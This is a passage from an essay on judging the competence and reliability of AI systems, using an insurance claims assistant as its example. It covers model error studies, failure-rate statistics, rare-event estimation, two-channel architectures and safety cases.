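A capability in this sense can differ widely from what users experience. Suppose the assistant, under the best available prompt, tries to settle 900 of 1,000 claims and gets 891 right, but answers the other 100 with an irrelevant standard letter. It succeeds on 99 percent of its attempts, but only 89.1 percent of claimants get a correct settlement. Storrs-Fox's objection about Emma applies here too. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this problem. They warn that a verdict is weaker if the model tries on only a narrow range of questions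 and, for cases where people care about what a model will do in practice, suggest reporting how often it tries.

Harding and Sharadin's test for trying also works poorly for models that are easily distracted. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the uneven abilities of language models, describes a word problem from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. A model that subtracts the 5 small kiwis gets 185, but might get 190 without the remark about size. If so, an irrelevant change alters its answer, so neither answer would count as an attempt under the test, and the mistake would never count against the model. Harding and Sharadin present the test as one option among several and accept that it will sometimes be inadequate.

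### An argument from easy cases

So far, nothing prevents a fallible system from being competent. It is harder to show that one could be *fully* competent, and there is a simple argument that today's systems are not:

1. A fully competent performer does not fail easy cases in normal conditions.
2. Current AI systems do fail easy cases in normal conditions.
3. Therefore, current AI systems are not fully competent.

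An easy case is one that almost every trained person gets right. Conditions are normal if the question is clear and the performer is fit to answer it. A professional fastball is not an easy case, so the batter is not a counterexample to the first premise.

Fully competent people sometimes slip. Experienced adjusters sometimes add up an invoice wrongly, and professional golfers sometimes miss short putts. Storrs-Fox, drawing on work by Chandra Sripada, traces such slips to randomness in neural processes and to the brain's misuse of its limited resources. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) lists fatigue, limited working memory and project pressure among the causes of human programming mistakes.

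Defenders of the premise might reply that a tired or distracted person is not in normal conditions, which is fair for an adjuster at the end of a double shift. But if every lapse of attention makes conditions abnormal, then conditions are normal only when nothing goes wrong, and the premise would be trivially true.

One can still accept the weaker premise that a fully competent performer rarely fails easy cases and doesn't usually fail on any whole category of them. If an adjuster settles 5,000 easy claims a year and makes mistakes on 10, her colleagues will probably still call her fully competent. They might reconsider if those 10 were the only hail damage claims she handled that year. An AI assistant with the same error rate that settles 10,000 easy claims a day would make 20 such mistakes a day. That number matters when the insurer decides whether to use the assistant, but it does not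 make the assistant less competent than the adjuster.

### Evidence that models fail easy questions

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for failures on questions that ought to be easy. They chose fifteen older benchmarks of skills such as arithmetic, logic and reading, on which models already did well. Developers commonly blamed the remaining errors on faulty questions. To check this, the team gave questions from each benchmark to several models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected the answer keys and removed questions with no clear answer, such as a problem that mentions ten cattle stalls and then twenty. Some faulty questions may remain, because the team did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with the key.

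The team then counted the mistakes of 24 models and model versions. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, did best, getting 13 of 2,752 text questions wrong, or about 0.5 percent. Every model made at least one mistake on a set of 274 school word problems. Most models also failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", because they took "it" to be the pen.

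Three of the models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, almost always named the first of two events when the researchers asked which happened second. The 13 mistakes by o1 could be slips like those people make, but getting the order of events wrong nearly every time shows a gap in competence.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that models often fail to use concepts they can explain. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to recognize examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed 40 percent of the time at both producing and editing examples. For recognition, the failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so a little over a quarter of the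 answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, and hold that no person would give such a combination of answers. But many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one, so failures to recognize examples are better evidence than failures to produce them. Even recognition could be hard, since the team hired behavioural scientists to judge which Reddit posts showed a psychological bias.

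Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. *Jagged Intelligence* argues that puzzling failures have persisted as systems improved, and reports that in 2025 every model the Apple researchers tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details. Evidence on the models of 2026 is less direct. In the repeated runs described earlier, these models sometimes failed at tasks they could also complete, but completing a task once does not show that it is easy. The second premise is well supported for models available in early 2025 but plausible and unproven for the newest models, which may no longer fail in these particular ways.

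### Three meanings of "fully competent"

If "fully competent" means never failing, no system that sometimes fails is fully competent, and the argument from easy cases is unnecessary. But no surgeon, pilot or adjuster is fully competent in this sense either, so the term cannot help anyone choose one. In medicine and other stochastic arts, even faultless practice sometimes fails, so this meaning suits only tasks like addition.

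If "fully competent" means meeting the standard of a practice, a fallible system can qualify, as the batter does. If trained adjusters get 1.5 percent of claims wrong and the assistant gets 1 percent wrong on the same mix, the assistant meets the numerical part of the standard. It might still fall short on conduct, since a practice may also require, for example, that an adjuster ask for a missing document. The law likewise compares a driver with one who is careful and competent, not with one who never errs. The argument from easy cases applies here only if the practice forbids such failures, as in fielding, where players are expected to hold nearly every easy catch.

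"Fully competent" can also mean having no systematic gap, which is a recognizable kind of case within the task that the performer usually gets wrong. A fallible system can meet this condition if its failures are scattered. The dice-rolling assistant has no such gap, while the repeatable one has gaps on foreign invoices and overlapping policies. The models that confused the order of two events were not fully competent readers in this sense. With the weaker first premise, the argument shows that any system with a known gap is not fully competent, but it does not show this for fallible systems in general.

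Someone still has to decide which kinds of case count, or every repeatable failure would be a separate gap. The insurer can also close a gap by narrowing the task. Harding and Sharadin remark that a man who has memorized only certain vases could still work for an auctioneer who never shows him any others. Similarly, the repeatable assistant might be fully competent to settle claims in the local currency under a single policy.

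### Errors that people would not make

*Jagged Intelligence* presents strange errors as a reason to doubt what AI systems can do. A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but a model may solve advanced mathematics and then fail a problem for schoolchildren, so its successes don't reliably show what else it can do.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams can test people's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. Let $F_h$ be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, and $F_l$ the set of ways in which language models do. An exam for people works if the correct interpretation is the only member of $F_h$ that leads to the correct answer to every question.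 But if $F_l$ contains misunderstandings that are not in $F_h$, a model can pass the exam while misunderstanding the concept in one of those ways.

Strange errors may also be harder to catch. Rousse and Scapini write that experienced practitioners sense when a familiar situation has turned unusual. But most agents in the reliability tests described earlier could barely tell their successes from their failures. Chacón Sartori adds that a person who notices a mistake can reflect and improve, while a model depends on checks that people define. He reports promising results from agents that check one another's code, although these agents often persist in early mistakes.

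On the other side, Sosa's definition concerns how often a performer succeeds, not what its failures look like. A claimant underpaid because of a bizarre misreading is no worse off than one underpaid by the same amount because an adjuster was tired. Unfamiliar errors can even be useful. If an adjuster and the assistant each get 1 percent of claims wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1 claim in 10,000, so comparing their answers would expose nearly all the mistakes. An assistant with human weaknesses would make more of its mistakes on the same claims as the adjuster, and the comparison would miss those.

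The second side seems right about what competence is, and the first seems right about how to establish it. A strange error is no worse than a familiar one with the same consequences, but a short exam written for people cannot establish that a system that makes strange errors is competent. If a trainee passes the adjusters' exam, the insurer can reasonably infer that she understands the work. To judge the assistant, the insurer needs its results on a random sample of the claims it will handle.

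## How much evidence a claimed failure rate needs

The lower the failure rate the insurer wants to demonstrate, the more claims it must test. An assistant that fails on 1 claim in 100,000 will usually get through 1,000 claims without a failure, but so will one that fails on 1 in 10,000.

### The rule of three

Suppose an assistant settles all $n$ claims in a test correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the claims are independent of one another, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any value of $p$ that would have given the result less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value that survives satisfies

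$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is $-2.996$. After 1,000 claims without a failure, the insurer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3 percent. A rate of 0.3 percent would still mean 30 wrong settlements a day. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical article on results with no failures, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

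The 95 percent means that testers who always use this rule will set the limit below the true rate at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this assistant's rate is below 0.3 percent, which depends on what the insurer believed before the test.

When a test does produce failures, the insurer can use an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the test would have a 2.5 percent chance of producing as few failures as it did, or fewer. Its lower end is the rate at which the test would have a 2.5 percent chance of producing as many failures as it did, or more. For 10 failures in 1,000 claims, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, or from 48 to 183 wrong settlements a day. Testing four times as many claims roughly halves the width, so 40 failures in 4,000 claims give an interval of 0.7 to 1.4 percent.

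Each failure also increases the number of claims the insurer must test to show a low failure rate. To show a rate of at most 0.1 percent, it needs 3,000 claims without a failure, about 4,700 with one failure, or about 17,000 with ten. It has to choose the length of the test beforehand. If it plans for 3,000 claims but extends the test to 4,700 whenever it sees a single failure, an assistant with a true rate of 0.1 percent gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to nearly 8 percent.

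### What the arithmetic assumes

These figures depend on four assumptions, one of which is that the trials are independent. Suppose the 1,000 claims come from 100 garages, ten from each, and the assistant reads a given garage's invoices either always correctly or always wrongly. The insurer then has only 100 independent trials, and seeing no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Running 100 claims ten times each also gives only 100 independent trials if the assistant always gives the same answer to the same claim.

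Pan and colleagues studied records of each time a Waymo test car left autonomous mode from December 2017 to November 2019. They found that these exits were clustered, with monthly counts varying about twice as much as they would if the exits were independent. Exits per mile seemed to be falling by about 2 percent a month, but once the researchers widened the margin of error to allow for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the fall from no change.

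The test cases must also come from real use, in the proportions of the operational profile. If the test leaves out second-language claims, which make up 4 percent of the total, a clean result limits the failure rate only on the other 96 percent. If the assistant fails on every second-language claim, the overall rate could be as high as 4.3 percent. Real use can also change after the test, as shopping habits did during the pandemic.

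The system must also stay the same. Suppose the insurer updates its assistant every month and tests each version on 1,000 new claims. After a year without failures it has 12,000 clean results, but these support a limit of 0.025 percent only if no update affected the failure rate. The 1,000 results for the current version support a limit of only 0.3 percent.

The remaining assumption is that the answer key is correct. If the adjusters who settled the old claims got 0.5 percent of them wrong, a perfect assistant would be marked wrong on 5 in 1,000. The insurer can remove these false failures by re-examining every case in which the assistant and the key disagree. That check won't find cases where both are wrong in the same way, which are likely if the assistant learned from the same adjusters' decisions. The insurer should therefore also re-examine a sample of the cases where they agree.

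### An audit of an answer key

SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for programming agents, has 500 tasks drawn from real software projects. In each task, the agent reads a problem report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI had three software engineers review each candidate task before releasing the set in 2024. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent and had risen only six points in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

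OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. One test, for instance, imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

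These percentages imply about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The best model had failed about 95 tasks. If those included all the flawed ones, only about 13 of its recorded failures were clearly due to the model. The true number is probably higher, because models passed some of the flawed tasks, possibly by relying on information from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning used information from the software's published release notes to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks, so those tasks had been in their training data.

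Flawed tests make models look worse than they are, and exposure in training makes them look better. These errors may not cancel out, and correcting the score requires knowing the size of both. Also, because the audit looked only at tasks that a model often failed, it was well suited to finding tests that reject good solutions, but not tests that accept bad ones.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. With this many errors, neither benchmark could support a claimed failure rate of 1 percent, however many tasks it had.

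### Rates too low to test

Even with a perfect answer key, the rule of three limits how low a failure rate testing can support in practice. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to support failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 by realistic random testing. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. If an adjuster needs 15 minutes to check each settlement, the checking would take 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. For a rate of 1 in a million, it would take more than 400 years.

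For the flight-control target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a test would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. Littlewood and Rushby describe a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. That fleet would fly about 10 million hours in total, so the test would need 300 such fleets flying for the full 33 years.

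Littlewood and Strigini pointed out this limit in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year and extended it to software with several separately written versions, because testers cannot confirm at such low rates that the versions fail independently. The difficulty is knowing beforehand that someone has built software with a rate of $10^{-9}$, and neither paper implies that building it is impossible.

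### Driverless miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

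Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. If people drove that far at the national fatality rate, there would be an average of 1.4 deaths, and about a quarter of the time there would be none. So even a record with no deaths would have shown only that Waymo's rate was below about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate.

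The same mileage provides strong evidence about more common events. Suppose people driving on the same streets have one injury crash every 500,000 miles. They would have about 254 such crashes in 127 million miles, so a fleet with only 130 over that distance would clearly have done better. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but not necessarily in the same proportion, since a computer may make a few severe mistakes that people don't make.

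Driving more miles doesn't remove the other assumptions. City taxis spend little time on icy country roads, so comparing them with a national average is misleading in either direction. Engineers also update the software while the miles accumulate, so the total covers more than one version of the system.

### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, because they have reviewed the design, analysed the code and perhaps watched similar systems at work. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test result. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate based on what was known before the test (the prior), multiplies each probability by the chance of getting the test result if that rate were the true one, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rescaled values, called the posterior, are the probabilities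 of each rate after the test.

Few people can state a probability for every possible failure rate, so researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs. The method then finds the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer among those that fit these beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) continues this work.

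Suppose the insurer adds a small program that blocks any payment above the policy's limit. Before testing this limit checker, its engineers are 90 percent sure that it would miss at most 1 excessive payment in 10,000. The insurer wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Write $\theta$ for the engineers' 90 percent, $\varepsilon$ for their 1 in 10,000 and $b$ for the insurer's 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and all the rest just above $b$, where a bad program has the best chance of surviving the test. After $n$ tests without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

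$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

With 1,000 tests, this is about 96 percent. The rule of three would have required 3,000 tests to support the same claim with 95 percent confidence, so the engineers' earlier work reduced the insurer's testing by two thirds.

The engineers' 90 percent may be wishful thinking. A sceptic who was 50 percent sure beforehand would be 71 percent sure after the same 1,000 tests, and would need about 3,300 tests to reach 95 percent. Taking the worst prior protects the insurer against details the engineers left unspecified, but not against their being overconfident in the 90 percent.

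Some statisticians prefer a prior that expresses ignorance, which can be done in more than one way. A prior that treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives a 99 percent probability to rates above 1 percent, which few engineers would believe of a carefully written program. Under a similar flat prior for failures per hour, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours, a result that Littlewood and Strigini made well known. A prior that is flat on a different scale would give a different answer. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids relying on a single prior by using imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single values.

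When a claimed failure rate is very low, an assessor's confidence in it after testing comes almost entirely from the prior. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a flight controller fails less than once in 10 billion hours. After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the formula still gives about 90 percent confidence that the controller fails less than once in a billion hours, because a controller ten times worse would almost certainly have passed the test too.

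Bayesian methods seem most useful when a test is large enough to correct a poor prior but too small to establish the failure rate on its own. They suit the limit checker better than the assistant, because engineers can read a short program and form a view of its faults, while for a retrained language model they have mainly the record of earlier versions.

### Estimating failures that a test is too small to contain

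Testers can get a kind of evidence from a language model that they can't get from a valve, because they can estimate the probability of a bad answer to each question even if every answer they have seen was good. They can do this by sampling many answers to the same question or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of questions.

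Each question has its own probability of getting a bad answer, and their method concentrates on the questions where that probability is highest. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They found that $-\ln Q(n)$ tends to fall as a power of $n$. Suppose $-\ln Q(n)$ is 16 at $n = 100$ and 8 at $n = 1{,}000$, so that it halves with each tenfold increase in $n$. It would then be 4 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 2 at $n = 100{,}000$. The four values of $Q(n)$ would be about 1 in 9 million, 1 in 3,000, 1 in 55 and 1 in 7. A test of 1,000 questions with one answer each would probably contain no failure, but the trend can be used to predict that a rarer question would often lead to one.

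Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk of harmful answers across 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the worst single question underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. They fitted the trend to only the ten highest values in each test, so a few unusual questions can change the forecast. They also assumed that users' questions come from the same source as the test questions, which is false if people deliberately search for weaknesses. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, far fewer than the billions that a popular model answers.

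Testers can also make failures more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models to give harmful answers more often. They weighted each of the altered model's answers by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the altered one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model once in 10, and each harmful answer is a thousand times less likely from the original. In 500 answers from the altered model, testers would see about 50 harmful ones. Each would count as a thousandth of a failure, for a total of 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or 1 in 10,000. If they drew 500 answers from the original instead, they would see no failures about 95 percent of the time.

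In their experiments, Angell and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even an exact figure for one wording is a poor guide to the figure for another.

The correction becomes unreliable if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If such a failure appears in the sample, it gets an enormous weight and the estimate jumps. Otherwise, testers get a low figure that looks steady but omits a whole kind of failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model,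 repeatedly shifting their effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

A related technique, splitting, treats a rare event as a series of less rare ones. If an answer must pass six stages before it fails, and one in ten of the answers that reach each stage passes it, the failure has a probability of one in a million, but testers can estimate each one-in-ten chance from a modest sample. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a version of this on very small models, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some of the rival methods gave an estimate of exactly zero for events that do occur, and others tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu found no single best method. A user who fears missing a danger may prefer a method that overestimates, while a user with many false alarms to investigate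 may not.

These methods let a test measure failure rates a few powers of ten lower, but the results still depend on the test's assumptions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates of one rare behaviour varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. Someone also has to specify which failure to look for, and a program or another model has to recognize it, so the estimates leave out any kind of failure that nobody thought of.

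### Reliable and perfect

An engineer who cannot show that a system fails rarely enough may still have reason to think it never fails. Littlewood and Rushby call a system *perfect* if it will not fail no matter how long people use it. Perfection differs from high reliability, although the two can look alike in a single use.

Two programs can each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on the next demand and still differ in long-run reliability. Suppose the first is known to fail on 1 demand in 1,000, while the second has a 99 percent chance of being perfect and a 1 percent chance of failing on 1 demand in 10. Over 10,000 demands, the first will almost certainly fail at least once, but the second has a 99 percent chance of never failing. A hundred successful tests would barely change the assessment of the first program. They would make it almost certain that the second is perfect, because a program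 that fails on 1 demand in 10 would very rarely pass them all.

The claims assistant failed 10 times, so it is not perfect, and it is hard to imagine claiming perfection for any large learned model. The limit checker could be perfect, because it is short enough for engineers to examine completely.

### One complicated channel and one simple one

Littlewood and Rushby use this difference to justify failure rates that testing alone cannot support. They started from the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody claimed it was free of faults. A second, much simpler protection system uses no software. Either system can shut down the reactor, so a shutdown fails only if both systems fail.

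Let $p$ be the probability that the complicated channel fails on a random demand, and $q$ the probability that the simple channel contains any fault at all. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair cannot fail. The pair therefore fails only if the complicated channel fails and the simple one has a fault.
2. Assume the worst about a faulty simple channel, namely that it fails whenever the complicated one does.
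3. Whether the simple channel has a fault is a fixed fact about it, the same for every demand. Once $p$ and $q$ are known, a failure of the complicated channel on some demand gives no further information about that fact, so the two probabilities multiply.

The probability of joint failure is therefore at most $p \times q$. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment above the policy limit on 1 claim in 1,000, and the limit checker has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault. Excessive payments then get through on at most 1 claim in 100,000, or one every ten days on average. The insurer should not expect to see that rate, because there is a 99 percent chance that the checker is perfect and none will ever get through, and a 1 percent chance that it has a fault and as many as ten a day could.

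In practice nobody knows $p$ and $q$ exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. If the assistant proposes excessive payments because the requirements were unclear, the people who wrote the checker may have misunderstood them too. Both programs might also read the limit from the same outdated file. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into one further probability, $C$, and assume that the pair always fails when a shared cause is present:

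$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le C + (1-C)\,p\,q.$$

With $C$ at 1 in 100,000, $p$ at 1 in 1,000 and $q$ at 1 in 100, the limit is about 2 in 100,000. If better channels lowered both $p$ and $q$ to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the limit would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of $C$. The figures for $C$ and $q$ are judgments, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors have no experience in estimating $q$.

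A 2005 incident shows how shared causes arise. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, while others held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used commands from whichever appeared healthier. The selected computer could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The pumps and the alarm therefore failed for the same reason, a mistaken criterion for judging whether a computer was healthy.

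### Why two similar models are not two channels

The argument for multiplying does not apply when an insurer has a second language model check the first, because neither model could plausibly be perfect. Both fail on some claims and not others, so when one fails, the claim is probably a hard one, and the other is more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose both models get 0.1 percent of easy claims wrong and 9.1 percent of hard ones, and a tenth of all claims are hard. Each then gets 1 percent wrong overall. Even if their mistakes are completely independent within each group, both fail with probability

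$$0.9\times 0.001^2 + 0.1\times 0.091^2 \approx 0.00083.$$

That is about 8 claims a day, whereas multiplying the two rates predicts 1. The general formula is that product plus a covariance, which measures how far the same claims are difficult for both models. Littlewood and Rushby report that experiments with conventional programs written by separate teams have shown the same effect.

Language models are likely to do worse than this example because developers train many of them on similar text by similar methods. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites work by Kim, Garg and colleagues that found substantial correlation between language models' errors, even when the models came from different companies.

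Unless it assumes something about how the failures are related, the insurer can say only that both models fail on the same claim at most 1 percent of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) looks for ways to certify combinations of agents without assuming independence. The simplest approach is to run both models on the same claims and count the joint failures, but the rule of three then applies to the pair, so the insurer would need 30,000 claims with no joint failure to show that both fail on at most 1 in 10,000. A second model can still be worth having, since 8 undetected mistakes a day are far fewer than 100.

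### What a proof adds

Engineers can support a claim of perfection with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every possible input, including those too rare to appear in any test. Engineers could prove, for example, that the limit checker never approves a payment larger than the limit on file, which would lower $q$. Littlewood and Rushby think values of $q$ between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for thoroughly analysed software.

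The probability doesn't fall to zero, because the engineers may have specified and proved the wrong property, their tools may contain errors, and the proof may not cover the equipment that supplies the data. In the A340, the fuel computer issued correct commands that never reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby therefore advise designers to have the simple channel check safety conditions for the whole system, such as how much fuel each tank holds, because mistakes often lie in the detailed requirements for a component.

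Engineers cannot fully prove the assistant correct, because it has no complete specification, but they can prove narrower properties of the software around it. If the insurer uses a limit checker that has been proved correct, it can be fairly sure that no claimant receives more than the limit on file. The proof does not cover a limit that was entered incorrectly, or a payment below the limit that should have been refused.

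## How safety cases treat the failures that remain

The insurer now has a test with 10 failures in 1,000 claims and a proof that its limit checker works. Neither shows by itself that the assistant is safe enough to launch. Engineers connect such results to that conclusion in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety.

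### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. The insurer can use ten failures in 1,000 old insurance claims to estimate next month's failure rate only if next month's claims resemble the old ones. Feakins and colleagues criticize a safety case template for AI systems that uses test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

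The top claim of a short safety case for the assistant might be that, for the next six months and with the present mix of insurance claims, the assistant is safe enough to settle them without a human check. The insurer's managers have decided what "safe enough" requires, and each requirement becomes a separate claim in the safety case.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. The assistant settles at most 2 percent of claims wrongly | Testers drew the test claims at random from recent ones, and the next six months will be similar | 10 failures in 1,000 claims, which gives an upper limit of about 1.8 percent |
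| B. No payment exceeds the policy limit on file | Every payment passes through the limit checker, which blocks any that is too large | A proof that the checker is correct, and a diagram of the payment system |
| C. Claimants who receive too little nearly always get the rest within a month | Underpaid claimants appeal, and staff deal with appeals promptly | In a trial, staff settled 196 of 200 appeals within a month |

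One more argument connects these rows to the top claim. If all three claims hold, wrong settlements are uncommon, none costs the insurer more than the policy limit, and underpaid claimants soon get their money. This layout also exposes weaknesses in the case. For example, the evidence for claim C shows how fast staff handle appeals, but it doesn't show that underpaid claimants appeal.

### Residual risk and residual doubt

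Even if every claim in the table is true, the assistant will probably get about 100 settlements a day wrong. This is the residual risk, the known risk that remains after the insurer has taken all its safety measures. A manager can budget for it and accept it, or decide that it is still too high. But the table may also be wrong. For example, the testers' sample may have been less random than they thought, or some payments may bypass the limit checker. Residual doubts are remaining reasons like these to think that the safety argument may be wrong.

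Residual doubt can matter far more than residual risk. Suppose engineers improve the assistant until they are 95 percent sure that it fails on at most 1 claim in 10,000, and know nothing about the other 5 percent. In the worst case, if they are wrong, it fails on every claim. The probability that it fails on the next claim could then be as high as

$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.0501.$$

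The limit is about 5 percent, or 500 times the rate the engineers claim, and nearly all of it comes from their 5 percent doubt about the claim. If they cut the assistant's failure rate a hundredfold but were still only 95 percent sure of the new rate, the limit would stay at about 5 percent. Becoming 99 percent sure of the original claim would lower it to about 1 percent without any change to the assistant.

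Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues gave the general rule in their 2011 paper on conservative claims. With a doubt of $x$ and a claimed failure rate of $y$, the probability of failure is at most $x + y - xy$. An engineer who wants to put the overall probability at 1 in 10,000 on this basis therefore needs a doubt smaller than 1 in 10,000, which hardly anyone could honestly claim. (The 95 percent here is a degree of belief, which the 95 percent in the rule of three is not, so an engineer can't simply carry that figure over.)

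The worst case is pessimistic, because engineers usually know something about the other 5 percent. For example, an assistant that failed on every claim would not have passed any test. Suppose the insurer is certain that the failure rate is at most 2 percent even if the engineers are wrong. The limit is then $0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.02$, or about 11 in 10,000, which is still 11 times the claimed rate.

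The insurer will most likely see one failure a day or fewer, rather than 11, but there is a 5 percent chance that it will see as many as 200 a day until somebody notices. It can't spread this kind of loss over many claims as it does with ordinary mistakes. However, it can quickly find out which situation it is in. If staff check 200 settlements at random and find no failures, the chance that the assistant has the 2 percent failure rate falls from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. The insurer can learn this way because a wrong settlement does limited harm, but nobody could wait for the first failures of a system that might kill thousands of people.

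### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence insufficient. The term comes from epistemology, where the philosopher John Pollock distinguished reasons to think a conclusion is false from reasons to think the evidence doesn't support it. A bank record of a payment above the policy limit would show that claim B is false. If the testers had left handwritten claims out of their sample, claim A might still be true, but the test would no longer support it. An error in the answer key would be a third kind of problem, because the test result itself would be wrong.

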